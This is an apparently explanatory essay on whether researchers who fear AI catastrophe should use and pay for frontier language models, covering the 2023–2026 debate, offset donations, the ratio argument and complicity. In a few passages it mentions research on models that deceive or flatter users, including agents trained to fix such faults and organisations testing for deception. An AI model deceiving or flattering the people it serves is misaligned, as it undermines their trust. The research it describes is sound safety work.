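# Should researchers who fear AI risk use frontier language models?

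## How the question arose and what the choices are

Many people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence think that much of the danger comes from the race to build larger models. Many of them also use and pay for these models. Since early 2023 they have argued about whether they should, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites with much of the field's informal discussion. The sums are small, often $20 a month, and some participants think the debate distracts from more useful work.

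### Frontier models and why some researchers fear them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. The leaders change every few months. In mid-November 2026 they included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi placed these two level on one index of capability and three points apart on another. The companies that train such models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier companies.

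Each model is built around a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and finished tasks. The companies found that results improve fairly regularly as they put more computing power, data and money into training. People in the field use "scaling" to mean increasing these inputs deliberately. Scaling is expensive, so a company that wants a larger model must raise the money from investors or earn it from customers, including subscribers.

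An AI system's behaviour comes from training, which selects whatever parameters score well, rather than from rules written by hand. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from those parameters what the system will aim at in situations that training did not cover. Alignment is the problem of making those aims match what people intend. The fear of catastrophe starts from the possibility that companies will build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, before anyone has solved alignment.

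Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned of AI risk for many years. Centrum.cz's *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod* reports that, in an October 2026 interview, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%. He argues that a capable enough system pursuing its own goals could treat people as an obstacle or as irrelevant, even without malice. If it could also develop technology, acquire resources and build its own infrastructure, it would stop depending on people. Present systems still need people for electricity, chips and maintenance, and there is no proof that any publicly available model could carry out such a scenario. Soares wants work on the most advanced general systems to stop, but he supports using AI for cancer research and road safety.

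His estimate is at the high end. Centrum.cz compares it with a survey, published in 2024, of 2,778 published AI researchers. About 68% of them thought good consequences from superintelligence were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, including extinction. These are opinions, not measurements, but they come from people who work in the field, including some at frontier companies. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a September post in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and concedes that his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

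For anyone who reasons this way, the speed of AI progress matters, because safety work needs time and capabilities work leaves less of it. Safety work is the technical research, policy work and advocacy that aim to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and capabilities work is the research and engineering that make AI systems more powerful.

### Five forms of access, and who receives the money

A free account is the cheapest way to use a frontier model. The company bears the computing cost, but it may gain conversations that it can use in later training, a larger audience to show investors, and in some cases advertising income. SRF's *Boykott gegen ChatGPT* put ChatGPT's audience in February 2026 at nearly 900 million people a week and listed the advertisements in the chatbot's interface among the things critics disliked.

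Subscribers pay the frontier company a flat monthly fee for higher limits or better models, regardless of how much they use the service. Heavy users can get a lot for that fee. Willison (2026), a software developer, had OpenAI's coding tool Codex work on a small game for 52 minutes in August and estimated that the session would have cost $23.28 at the company's pay-per-use prices, but he paid only his usual subscription. Because list prices are not the company's costs, we can't tell from his estimate whether OpenAI lost money on him.

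Those pay-per-use prices apply to the application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. The company bills by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. In Willison's session, the model processed about 700,000 new tokens, reread 32.5 million stored ones and wrote 148,000. Researchers who need to ask a model thousands of questions, for instance to test how often it deceives, generally use an API, so their bills rise with the size of the experiment.

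Many people have access to frontier models through an employer, who signs the contract and pays. The employer may not deal with the model's developer at all. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of how Microsoft introduced such tools to its staff, used GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, for its analysis and first draft. The underlying models were mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus. In such cases the reseller collects the fee and pays the developer, and the user may not know which company's model they are using.

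Finally, there are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Users who do so pay to buy or rent the computers but need not pay the developer. Open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones.

### The debate since 2023

Frontier models help people do safety work, but buying access to them supports the companies whose pace those people fear.

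OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus in February 2023 for $20 a month, and on 14 March it gave subscribers GPT-4, by far the strongest model then on sale. Two days later, in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) described both sides of the conflict and announced that he would subscribe and donate an equal sum to organisations working on AI risk. Readers' replies differed. One had been wondering whether his own subscription was ethical. Another was surprised that so few people objected even to unpaid use, since it also supplies data and encourages investment. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, thought that tracking such small harms caused more stress than it was worth. Around the same time, other forum members were considering a boycott of the paid service.

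The argument focused on OpenAI in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, left the company. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and some LessWrong users cancelled their subscriptions. The discussion of donations developed more slowly, and Michael Dickens did not publish the first calculation of how much a subscriber would have to give to offset the harm of subscribing until October 2025.

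The mass campaign of 2026 came from outside the field. QuitGPT, which Geo News' *'QuitGPT' explained* (2026) dates to early February, urged people to leave ChatGPT because of OpenAI's political ties and was hardly concerned with extinction. By 26 February, members of the Effective Altruism Forum were debating the historian Rutger Bregman's case for a boycott in a thread titled *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*. The campaign was still drawing attention in June, when Caswell (2026) reported on it in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. On 9 September, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called for a public boycott of generative AI as a whole. He objects that the companies are taking irreversible risks without public consent, though he does not worry much about extinction himself. Anthropic, the usual choice of people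 who leave OpenAI, has also drawn objections. On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public on the stock market, Zvi listed a protest at the company among the week's ways to get involved.

### From occasional chat to coding agents

Meanwhile, the tools changed, and so did what a researcher would give up by not using them. In March 2023 Ladish described chatbots that helped him research and learn. *LLMs for Alignment Research*, an essay from the period when people used models mainly through chat, reports that they helped much more with coding than with technical questions about alignment. A model's code might be junk, but a user could keep pointing out the faults until it ran.

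Even help with code alone was useful, because much safety research consists of experiments on models, which are run in software. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a guide for people doing such research, Hughes and Perez write that when Perez judges collaborators, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly.

Coding agents then took over much of the typing. In a coding agent, a model reads a project's files, writes code, runs it, and tries again if there are errors, while a person directs it and checks the result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best known. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, dates the change to December 2025, when he thinks coding agents went from basically not working to basically working. The same discussion includes a sceptic who thought that only the attention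 paid to agents had changed.

No published survey appears to measure AI use among safety researchers. The nearest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are. For an analysis of time savings, METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026, about 760 each. Seven people at one organisation cannot represent the field, but these seven clearly used AI daily in their work.

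METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. Half regularly used Claude Code. On average, respondents had programmed for twelve years, but had used AI to do so for only 19 months and agents for only seven months. METR drew this convenience sample from GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may well be over-represented. METR's staff also took part, but the published results for them cover how much they think they gain from AI, not how often they use it.

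Other surveys are useful mainly for comparison. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents. Safety researchers write far more code than most social scientists and presumably use these tools more, though how much more is a guess. Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and noted that its alignment and safety staff use Claude to visualize their data. They work for the company that makes the tool, so their habits are weak evidence about anyone else's.

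Two examples show how far the dependence can go. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells newcomers to the field that the most productive safety researchers code with AI, and advises newcomers to do the same. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines how frontier companies change their published safety policies without announcing it. Its author used Claude models to help classify 710 commitments in those policies, then had the models repeat the classification three times as a check and classify 249 disputed items afresh without seeing the earlier answers. Although the author settled every disputed case personally, this outside check on frontier companies relied partly on a product made by one of them.

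The most extensive use is to have the model do the research itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, each assigned one known fault, such as deception or flattery of the user. An agent searches the literature, proposes a remedy, trains the faulty model for about half an hour on a single processor, measures the result and repeats the process. The agents' best methods could beat ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The comparison was not quite even, since the humans had up to eight hours to develop one idea and the agents could revise theirs over many rounds.

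The same person can also worry deeply about AI and use it every day. In early December 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan even for an aligned one. In the same issue, he mentioned that he was mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

### The options

Someone in this position can do one of four things.

- Use and pay: take whichever model suits the work, buy as much access as the work needs, and treat the fee as an ordinary cost of research.
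- Abstain: decline frontier models altogether, free accounts included.
- Use selectively: keep using AI, but choose the provider, the model or the form of access so as to give less support to the companies one objects to. Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic counts, and so does running an open-weight model at home.
- Pay and offset: buy access and also make a donation meant to undo the expected harm of the purchase.

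A boycott is an organised refusal to buy from a company in order to change its conduct or standing. It can go with selective use, as when QuitGPT asks people to leave one provider, or with abstention, as when Marcus asks them to leave all providers.

People who agree about the danger still choose differently because they disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether customers' money speeds up scaling, which depends largely on whether the frontier companies are funding-constrained, meaning that they would do more of their current work if they had more money. The second is how large the marginal effect of one more subscriber or one more dollar is. The third is how much the models help safety work, measured by uplift, the gain in a person's output over what the next best tool would have allowed. For a researcher choosing between Claude and an open-weight model, uplift is the gain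 from using Claude instead of that model, which may be much smaller than the gain over using no AI.

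## The case for using the models and paying for them

The best-known argument for using the models and paying for them comes from Ladish, who also donates to make up for what he pays. He thinks that OpenAI and, to varying degrees, its rivals are scaling recklessly. But in March 2023 he advised people who fear an AI catastrophe to pay for the models even if they never make offsetting donations.

### The handicap argument

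Ladish thought it would be "quite bad for the world" if conscientious people refused to use the tools, because they would fall behind in areas that matter, including alignment and policy. Engineers who do not fear AI have no reason to give up tools that save them time, so only people who worry about it would abstain. Safety work would slow down while capabilities work continued as before, and the frontier companies would lose a little revenue.

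Refusing to use language models would have been a modest handicap in 2023. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Ladish's post, one reader described getting a starter program running without carefully reading the documentation, then learning what the options did while it ran. Things broke, but the reader found it easier to look up the fault than to start from scratch. Coding agents now do much more of the work, so refusing them is presumably a bigger handicap, though how much bigger depends on the task.

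The essay *AI for AI safety* observes that alignment researchers can benefit from the same coding, writing and brainstorming tools as everyone else, and from the same engineering tools as other machine-learning researchers. The people training the next frontier model have those tools too, so using them does not put safety researchers ahead. Ladish's claim is therefore only that researchers who abstain would fall behind. How far behind they would fall depends on what they use instead.

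### Knowing the systems

Ladish also found chatbots useful for understanding AI systems. Some researchers have to use the models to do their jobs. Anyone who wants to test whether Claude deceives its users has to send prompts to Claude, and only Anthropic and its resellers can provide access. Open-weight models are enough for some experiments, but a result from a weaker model may not hold for a stronger one. If every worried researcher abstained, only the companies that make the most capable models and people who worry less would test them.

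Other people use the models more to become familiar with them than to gather data. BlueDot Impact tells newcomers that coding with AI will give them better intuitions about how models behave and which research directions are worth pursuing. In Transformer's *How I use AI as a journalist*, the writer reports taking up the tools partly to understand them better, and says it worked. Familiarity can also affect large decisions. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its head of AI grantmaking lists "my own day-to-day use of AI" among the reasons for now expecting transformative AI sooner than before. Coefficient Giving is one of the field's largest funders, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

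Familiarity with the models also goes out of date. Webster (2026), in *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*, recalls that it was easy to laugh at early models that suggested putting glue in pizza cheese, and then move on. Someone who stopped using the models in 2023 would have no first-hand knowledge of agents that run experiments.

Even so, researchers can keep up with how models behave with much less than daily paid use. A few hours with each new release might be enough for many people, and a free account would often do. Users' impressions are also a poor guide to how much the models help. Webster, whose full-time job is getting Coefficient Giving's staff to use AI well, warns that AI can make people feel faster when they are only writing more text.

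### The ratio argument

Neither argument shows that the benefit is larger than the harm. A commenter called TheoC raised that question the day after Ladish posted, writing that paying for ChatGPT Plus was probably very harmful in expectation unless the buyer was using it directly for alignment work. Neel Nanda thought "very harmful" was unreasonably strong, because so many people used these products that Ladish's effect would be negligible.

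TheoC answered that having many other users does not make one user's effect small in absolute terms, because an AI catastrophe would do so much harm. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people, an expected loss of 800 million lives. If one subscriber is responsible for five billionths of that loss, the subscriber's share is four lives, which few people would call negligible.

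Nanda accepted the point in principle and replied with a comparison. Let H be the expected harm from AI, s the share of it that a customer adds by paying, and b the share that the same customer's work removes. Paying adds sH and working removes bH, so the customer does more good than harm if

bH > sH, which is the same as b > s.

Raising H, the number of lives at stake, from 800 million to all future generations multiplies the harm from the subscription and the benefit from the research by the same factor. The comparison therefore depends only on how much the subscription adds to the risk and how much the research reduces it. Nanda judged that Ladish's job did vastly more to reduce the risk than one user's part of ChatGPT did to increase it. He estimated that user's part by dividing ChatGPT's whole impact by several million users and assigning some of the result to OpenAI, Microsoft and others.

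A later discussion used much the same reasoning. In *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, Watts wished his subscription money could go to an independent safety organisation. A commenter told him not to worry about paying $20 a month to improve his productivity, and suggested comparing the percentage increases in spending on safety and on capabilities. The commenter did not consider the probability of doom a major crux, as one would expect if H cancels.

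Current revenue figures give a rough estimate of s. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, so a subscriber supplies 4.8 billionths of it. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, of which $240 is 3.5 billionths. If all of H comes from OpenAI and rises in proportion to its revenue, s is the larger share, 4.8 billionths for a year's subscription.

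Nobody has measured b, so we have to assume a value. Suppose a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year and the whole field spends $1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving alone is committing. The researcher then accounts for one five-thousandth of the field's spending. If a year of the field's work removes 1% of H, one researcher's b is 2,000 billionths, about 400 times s.

The assumption about s could be wrong in either direction. Other companies are responsible for some of the danger, which makes s smaller, but revenue also attracts investment, which makes s larger. Dickens (2025) reasons in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* that revenue raises a company's valuation and so lets it raise and spend more capital. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that investors treat annualised revenue as the clearest signal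 of demand. One of Ladish's LessWrong readers suggested that s might be negative, since steady product income could free OpenAI from short-term venture funding and make it less reckless. Later events give that idea little support, because Anthropic still raised $81 billion in its public offering after its revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year.

The argument is also stronger than it was in 2023, because the companies have grown. Ladish described OpenAI as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. His $240 a year would have been 480 billionths of $500 million, a hundred times the present figure. The safety field was smaller then, so each researcher made up more of it, but probably not a hundred times more.

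### What the subscription adds to the work

A researcher who cancels ChatGPT keeps working, so the world loses only what the subscription added to their work. The calculation so far counts all of their work as a benefit of the subscription.

If b now stands for what the researcher would achieve with the next best tool, and u for the uplift as a fraction of that, the subscription adds ub to the good done. The test becomes ub > s, or u > s/b. In the example, s/b is 0.24%, or about five hours in a working year of 2,000 hours. Many researchers would expect to gain that much time in a week or two.

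The result depends heavily on the invented value of b and on how much the researcher spends. Someone running large experiments through an API could spend far more than $240. The table below repeats the calculation for less optimistic views of safety work and for a yearly bill of $50,000.

| Share of H removed by one year of all safety work | One researcher's b | Uplift needed to justify $240 | Uplift needed to justify $50,000 |
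|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 billionths | 0.24% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 200 billionths | 2.4% | 500% |
| 0.01% | 20 billionths | 24% | 5,000% |

An ordinary subscription is easy to justify in the first two rows. In the last row it requires a substantial gain, so a person who thinks safety research achieves almost nothing has a weaker case for subscribing than one who thinks it works. The larger bill is harder to justify, though a gain of 50% may be realistic if several researchers share the bill or if their experiments are impossible without it. But Nanda's argument was about $20 a month, so someone who pays the larger bill can't rely on it.

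In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who was then tracking the safety practices of frontier companies, replied to a LessWrong user who had cancelled a ChatGPT subscription in protest. He wrote that when individuals on the site boycott an AI company, they generally hurt its revenue and reputation much less than they hurt themselves, and he advised people to "use the most powerful AI tools". He compared only what the company and the user lose from the boycott, which is a better comparison than one that includes the rest of the user's career. But he didn't estimate either loss, and the user's can be close to zero. Several people in the same discussion had already switched to Claude and thought it was at least as good as ChatGPT.

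The sign of b is also in question. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Wiblin, Nanda defended the view that safety work that doesn't advance capabilities a bit is probably bad safety work, because making models do what people want also makes them more useful. He thinks researchers should ask whether a project advances safety more than capabilities. If it doesn't, b is negative, and a tool that speeds up the project adds to the harm.

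For people who do no safety work, b is zero, so nothing cancels and the four lives in the invented case above remain. Nanda answered that even for them, donating to something like the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, probably matters far more than the subscription. That may be true, but they could donate and also cancel the subscription. TheoC's original objection was aimed at these users, and the ratio argument does not answer it.

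TheoC also replied that individual choices help to set norms and so affect many other users. Nanda agreed that influence counts but doubted that an abstainer would persuade more than about five people on average, and he noted that if those people persuade others, the credit has to be shared. Even if six people cancel instead of one, s in the example rises only to about 29 billionths. If the people persuaded are also safety researchers, the lost work multiplies along with the withheld money, and the result of the comparison is the same. Persuasion favours abstention mainly when it reaches people who gain little from the models or do unrelated work.

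### The cost of worrying

Nanda cared more about whether Ladish should think about the subscription at all than about whether he should subscribe. He wrote that worrying over tiny fractions of one's impact is stressful and leads people to use their time and energy badly. His comparison with the whole job is the right one for this purpose, because the attention would otherwise go to the job.

When TheoC compared the subscription to flying and eating meat, Nanda said that many effective altruists worry too much about those too, and that by their own standards fewer of them should be vegan. He suspected that such concerns often come from wanting to be a good person who avoids causing harm, and that people calculate the consequences afterwards. He acknowledged that this was not an actual argument.

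Another commenter, Peter Hartree, wrote that if Ladish's time was worth $500 an hour, it might not have been worth thinking so carefully about sums this small. At that rate, the full $480 that Ladish expected to pay over two years would buy a little less than an hour. Hartree also thought that such a donation could backfire as a signal, because Hartree's first reaction to hearing of one would be that the donor had lost focus on what mattered.

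David Reinstein replied that Ladish was thinking the question through in public so that other people could use the answer. An hour of one person's thought is well spent if it saves fifty readers an hour each. Reinstein added that if Ladish's time is that valuable, the reason may be that his insight is valuable, including on this question.

Hartree's sum also assumes that the harm is about as large as the bill. TheoC denied this, and in the invented case a $240 subscription causes four deaths. The argument from attention therefore depends on the ratio argument, or something like it, to show that the harm is minor compared with what else the person could be doing. The argument from attention also applies to any settled habit. Someone who cancels once and never thinks about it again has spent no more attention than someone who subscribes once and forgets, although the person who cancels may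 work more slowly as a result.

### From permission to duty

In 2023, people on this side mostly argued that it was acceptable for worried researchers to use the models. Since 2025, several researchers and funders have argued that worried researchers should use them, and use them more.

Nanda, who by then led a Google DeepMind team studying the internal workings of models, told Wiblin that anyone entering a field without using language models is "making a mistake". He meant using them with their weaknesses in mind, for example by asking a model to test one's understanding of a paper instead of asking for a summary. His advice calls for some caution because his employer makes frontier models. But he had hardly used language models in his own daily life until a few months earlier, which suggests that he was judging them by whether they worked for him.

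In the 2025 post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds a time element to the handicap argument. Companies will automate capabilities work, and safety work is already neglected by comparison. If safety researchers do not use each model as soon as it can help, they lose some progress immediately, and the next model is less safe than it could have been because the missing work was not there to build on. The author thinks current models can carry out procedures that people have designed, such as writing tests for bad behaviour or labelling the features found inside a network, but is much more doubtful that they can come up with the research ideas themselves.

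*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a post by an interpretability researcher, says that safety researchers who are not actively trying to speed up their work with agents should be. It opposes pushing capabilities as far as possible to help alignment research and then stopping, because AI development with more momentum would take longer to stop. Two months later, the researcher lowered the expected speedup for the current stage of the project from 3–5x to 1.5–2x.

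Others treat slow adoption as a problem for the whole field. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues that people who work on existential risk undervalue useful applications of AI and that many more of them should work on them. In *Who are the best people you know at using LLMs for productivity?*, alejoacelas (2025) says that two Forethought researchers think 30% of the community should do this work. It includes building and applying new tools, which takes much more than having a subscription.

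Webster recommends that every organisation make one person responsible for using AI effectively, and suggests copying Coefficient Giving's methods, which include written guides, half-hour individual sessions, and a channel where staff share what worked and what failed. One biosecurity researcher there reports working five to ten times faster with teams of agents. Nobody seems to have checked that number, and Webster worries that staff could spend a long time automating a task that takes minutes. Webster does not discuss how the payments affect the companies that receive them.

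*AI should not be used for research writing tasks* objects to what it calls an implicit assumption among effective altruists that AI should be used for all writing. Webster, though an enthusiast, partly agrees, and started the Coefficient Giving post over after finding the AI version too bad to use.

Heavier use also costs more. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to consider budgeting more for computing power, and the Apollo post asks what safety method could turn $1 billion of computing into a predictable increase in safety. Much of that money could go to companies that rent out computers, for work on open-weight models. If the full $1 billion went to OpenAI, it would equal 2% of the company's annualised revenue, about four million times the share from the $20 subscriber Nanda was defending.

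## The case for abstaining

The ratio argument compares the harm a subscription does with the good it makes possible. Many people who refuse to pay reject that comparison because they think nobody should fund something they believe may kill people, however small the payment. Others accept the comparison but think it leaves out some harms of using the models, such as damage to a critic's credibility or a researcher's independence.

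### Complicity

In May 2024, after the leaders of OpenAI's superintelligence team resigned, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum cancelled a ChatGPT subscription and urged others to do the same. The writer thought that people who feared AI could reasonably have either subscribed or not before the resignations, but that OpenAI had now lost the staff who made its concern for safety believable. The writer saw no excuse for paying a company that was trying to build something one feared. The writer also asked readers to stop using the free version, because their data might be worth more to OpenAI than their subscription fees.

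Around the same time, LessWrong users discussed what would make them stop paying for access. One had never paid, believing that every company selling access was part of an unsafe race and that doing without was a minor loss. Another had kept paying because well-informed people with similar fears worked at OpenAI and evidently didn't think it was a horrible place. That user lost this reassurance when some of those people left and raised the alarm. A third cancelled partly because the safety team was broken up, and partly because they expected to use ChatGPT less and Claude had become available in Europe.

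These cancellations are weak evidence of a movement to abstain. The Effective Altruism Forum writer also subscribed to Claude, and promised to drop it if Anthropic fell short on safety. Another LessWrong user, who paid for no chatbots, still used several free ones. Most of these people objected to funding a particular company, and few gave up frontier models.

*How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, a LessWrong question, raises a broader objection while accepting that one person's use makes almost no difference. Suppose someone killed your family, got away with it and now runs the best restaurant in town. Most people would not eat there, even if doing so had no bad consequences. Thomas Kwa, who thought using chatbots was a "no-brainer", replied that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT out of recklessness, not malice. Another reader answered that people would avoid a reckless killer's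 restaurant too.

The comparison explains the disgust better than it explains complicity, because the killing is over and buying a meal does not fund more of it. AI companies have not yet caused the catastrophe that people fear, so paying them could contribute to it.

Philosophers have tried to say when someone shares the blame for a harm that would have happened anyway. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many planes took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, every crew member could deny responsibility for it. Kutz proposes instead that people are accountable for what a group does together when they act with the intention of doing their share of it, whatever difference they make.

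An engineer who helps Anthropic train a frontier model has that intention. A subscriber usually just wants a program to run, and may hope that the company fails. Kutz treats people who merely help a wrongdoer, or who each add a little pollution, as harder cases.

Some activists also blame participants. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had written that technology built by companies like Anthropic had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future, and he later announced that he was joining Anthropic. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an introduction to an interview with Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, reports that she called him a "sellout". On Kutz's account, her charge has some force because Carlsmith knowingly joined work he considered this dangerous. The charge does not automatically apply to someone who pays Anthropic $20 a month.

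The account covers customers only if we add the premise that anyone who knowingly supplies the means for a wrong shares the blame for it. A shopkeeper who sells poison to a man he knows is planning a murder shares the blame, even if he only wants the sale. A subscriber is in a similar position if the company is doing wrong, the subscriber knows it, and the subscriber's money helps the company do it.

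The most disputed of these conditions is that the money helps the company's research. In the restaurant discussion, Brendan Long argued that a frontier company that needed another billion dollars would simply sell stock, so his $20 would slightly raise the stock price and add nothing to research. If he is right, this condition is not met.

Even a very strict rule against harm forbids using a model only if that use causes harm. Bowman, in *Against Vibes Part 2*, holds that harm always outweighs pleasure and that any action that causes harm, however small, is unethical. Yet Bowman doubts that merely using a model, or even paying for it, is wrong, because the industry's revenue is small compared with the support it gets from investors and lenders. Bowman claims that the industry would keep all its power even if everyone on earth boycotted it.

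That was always a bold claim, and with OpenAI's annualised revenue now at $50 billion, it is hard to believe. Bowman also concedes in an addendum that usage figures may encourage further investment, and calls this a "pretty compelling" reason mere use might be wrong. So the argument from complicity depends on users making some contribution, but not on its size.

Even then, the rule needs a limit. A commenter on the May 2024 post pointed out that thousands of people who help supply ordinary goods subscribe to ChatGPT, so people who cancel still fund OpenAI indirectly whenever they shop. An abstainer can reasonably answer that buying bread is different from paying OpenAI for the product whose sales justify its next model. Bowman's principle that people are responsible only for consequences they can reasonably foresee would also exclude most of the supply chain.

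Safety researchers who refuse to use the models may also prevent fewer deaths. On the invented figures used earlier, a year's subscription adds about four expected deaths and one researcher's work prevents about 1,600. If the subscription makes the researcher 10% more productive, refusing it avoids contributing to those four deaths but leaves about 160 unprevented. A person could still refuse on the grounds that causing a death is more than 40 times worse than failing to prevent one, but that is a large difference to defend. If safety work achieves only a hundredth as much, refusing leaves fewer than two deaths unprevented, compared with the four that the subscription adds. The argument from complicity applies best to people who use the models for unrelated work or for fun.

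### The comparison with vegetarians

Many vegetarians don't claim that avoiding meat saves any particular animal. Alexei, who answered the restaurant question, sees giving up ChatGPT as a similar moral choice. He does not want to be militant about it, and he says he will go on loving the people around him who use it. He answers the objection that one subscriber makes little difference by saying that a consumer's only leverage is their own choices.

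A LessWrong user who had been vegetarian for decades avoided contributing to animal harm on principle and tended to disregard arguments about impact, believing it important that some people refuse to participate. The user cared less about principle with AI, because "a moral stance means nothing in a world where we lose". They saw reducing the risk of extinction as a matter of "cold calculation", though the calculation might still come out against paying.

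The reasoning seems to be that vegetarians can achieve something even while factory farming continues, by preserving a standard that later generations may adopt. If humans went extinct, there would be no later generations, so a record of having refused to use frontier models would be worth nothing unless the refusal made extinction less likely.

The May 2024 post questioned this kind of reasoning. An animal activist could say that eating factory-farmed meat saves time that can be spent helping animals. The calculation might even be correct, but the author thought a broader view of ethics would discourage the argument. A commenter replied that killing a sentient creature or eating its flesh may be wrong in itself, whereas using a chatbot matters only through its effect on AI risk.

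The commenter's distinction is weaker than it looks. If Marcus is right that the frontier companies need the public's consent for the risks they take, they are already wronging people, even if no catastrophe happens, just as a drunk driver wrongs other people on the road even if he hits no one. There would then already be a wrong for a customer to take part in, but whether the customer does so still depends on whether the money helps.

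Giving up AI is also a bigger sacrifice than giving up meat. *Why not just boycott LLMs?*, a post that urged readers not to sign up for Bing or ChatGPT, cited Germany as an encouraging example because the number of vegans there doubled between 2016 and 2020. Readers replied that being vegan closes off very few well-paid jobs. One argued that if cooking meat were among the best-paid and most respected jobs, a person might do more good by eating enough meat to stay good at the job and using the income and free time to work for systemic change. Another expected that at most 1–10% of a population would keep to a boycott, and that those who did would be in a much worse position to work on AI safety.

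The post had largely anticipated these replies. Its author asked readers to be pragmatic, and suggested that people who couldn't abstain should imitate "flexitarians", who eat little meat, by using the models as little and as late as possible. The author saw little to lose by abstaining, because few employers or universities expected people to use AI at the time. The author also suspected that some people who called the tools essential for their work simply found them exciting or didn't want to feel left behind.

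That suspicion is still reasonable, but the rest of the argument depended on researchers losing little by refusing to use the models, and the author expected that anyone competing with enthusiasts might soon have to use them. Because of coding agents, people whose research consists of software experiments now lose much more by refusing. Someone who mainly reads, talks to officials or writes about policy may still lose little.

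### Credibility

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed reasons for and against boycotting ChatGPT Plus. One reason in favor was integrity. People might take a critic more seriously if the critic had given up the product, and the sacrifice could start conversations. For example, a friend might ask about the new ChatGPT, hear that the author had decided not to sign up, and want to know why. The author also noted that animal rights activists are usually vegetarian or vegan and that some climate activists don't fly.

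Abstaining can only persuade people who know about it. People notice when someone declines meat at a shared meal, but they don't see when someone decides not to buy an AI subscription. A vegan on LessWrong made this point in 2024 while explaining why paying for AI was less of a concern, and another replied that about seven years of veganism had probably not influenced anyone else. Abstainers who want to influence people therefore have to announce their choice, and listeners may draw the wrong conclusion from it. One reply to *Why not just boycott LLMs?* predicted that boycotters would come to look like irrelevant Luddites, and compared them to people who left social media for good reasons that then no longer reached those who stayed.

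Experience with the models can also make a critic more convincing. Bowman, who teaches at a university and tries to restrict the use of these models there, uses commercial ones because "using them is necessary to understand them and to educate others". But he gets some of them free through the university and has spent only $10 of his own money on experiments, so he didn't need a subscription to learn about them. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, an appeal to people who hate AI, the programmer Cecile (2026) says she used to share their scepticism. She warns, from what she has seen and heard herself, that something real is coming, and adds that boycotts cannot eliminate AI.

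Some users who worry about AI risk keep their use of AI secret. To avoid adding to AI's reputation for usefulness, one LessWrong user had a policy of hiding any use from everyone except people who feared extinction enough to vote quickly to shut the field down. Secrecy lets people benefit from the tools without advertising them, but a public campaigner against AI who was caught hiding their use would look much worse than one who had been open from the start.

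Nobody seems to have tested whether abstaining makes critics of AI more persuasive. The effect probably depends largely on what the critic is asking for. It is hypocritical to tell the public to cancel ChatGPT while paying for it, but a critic who asks governments to stop companies from training more powerful models can use an existing model without contradiction, because that model would remain legal.

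### What groups that seek a halt do

A commenter on the 2023 list thought the case for a boycott would be stronger if there were a coherent activist movement around AI safety. Several groups are now trying to stop the development of more powerful AI, but they mostly don't ask their supporters to give up today's models.

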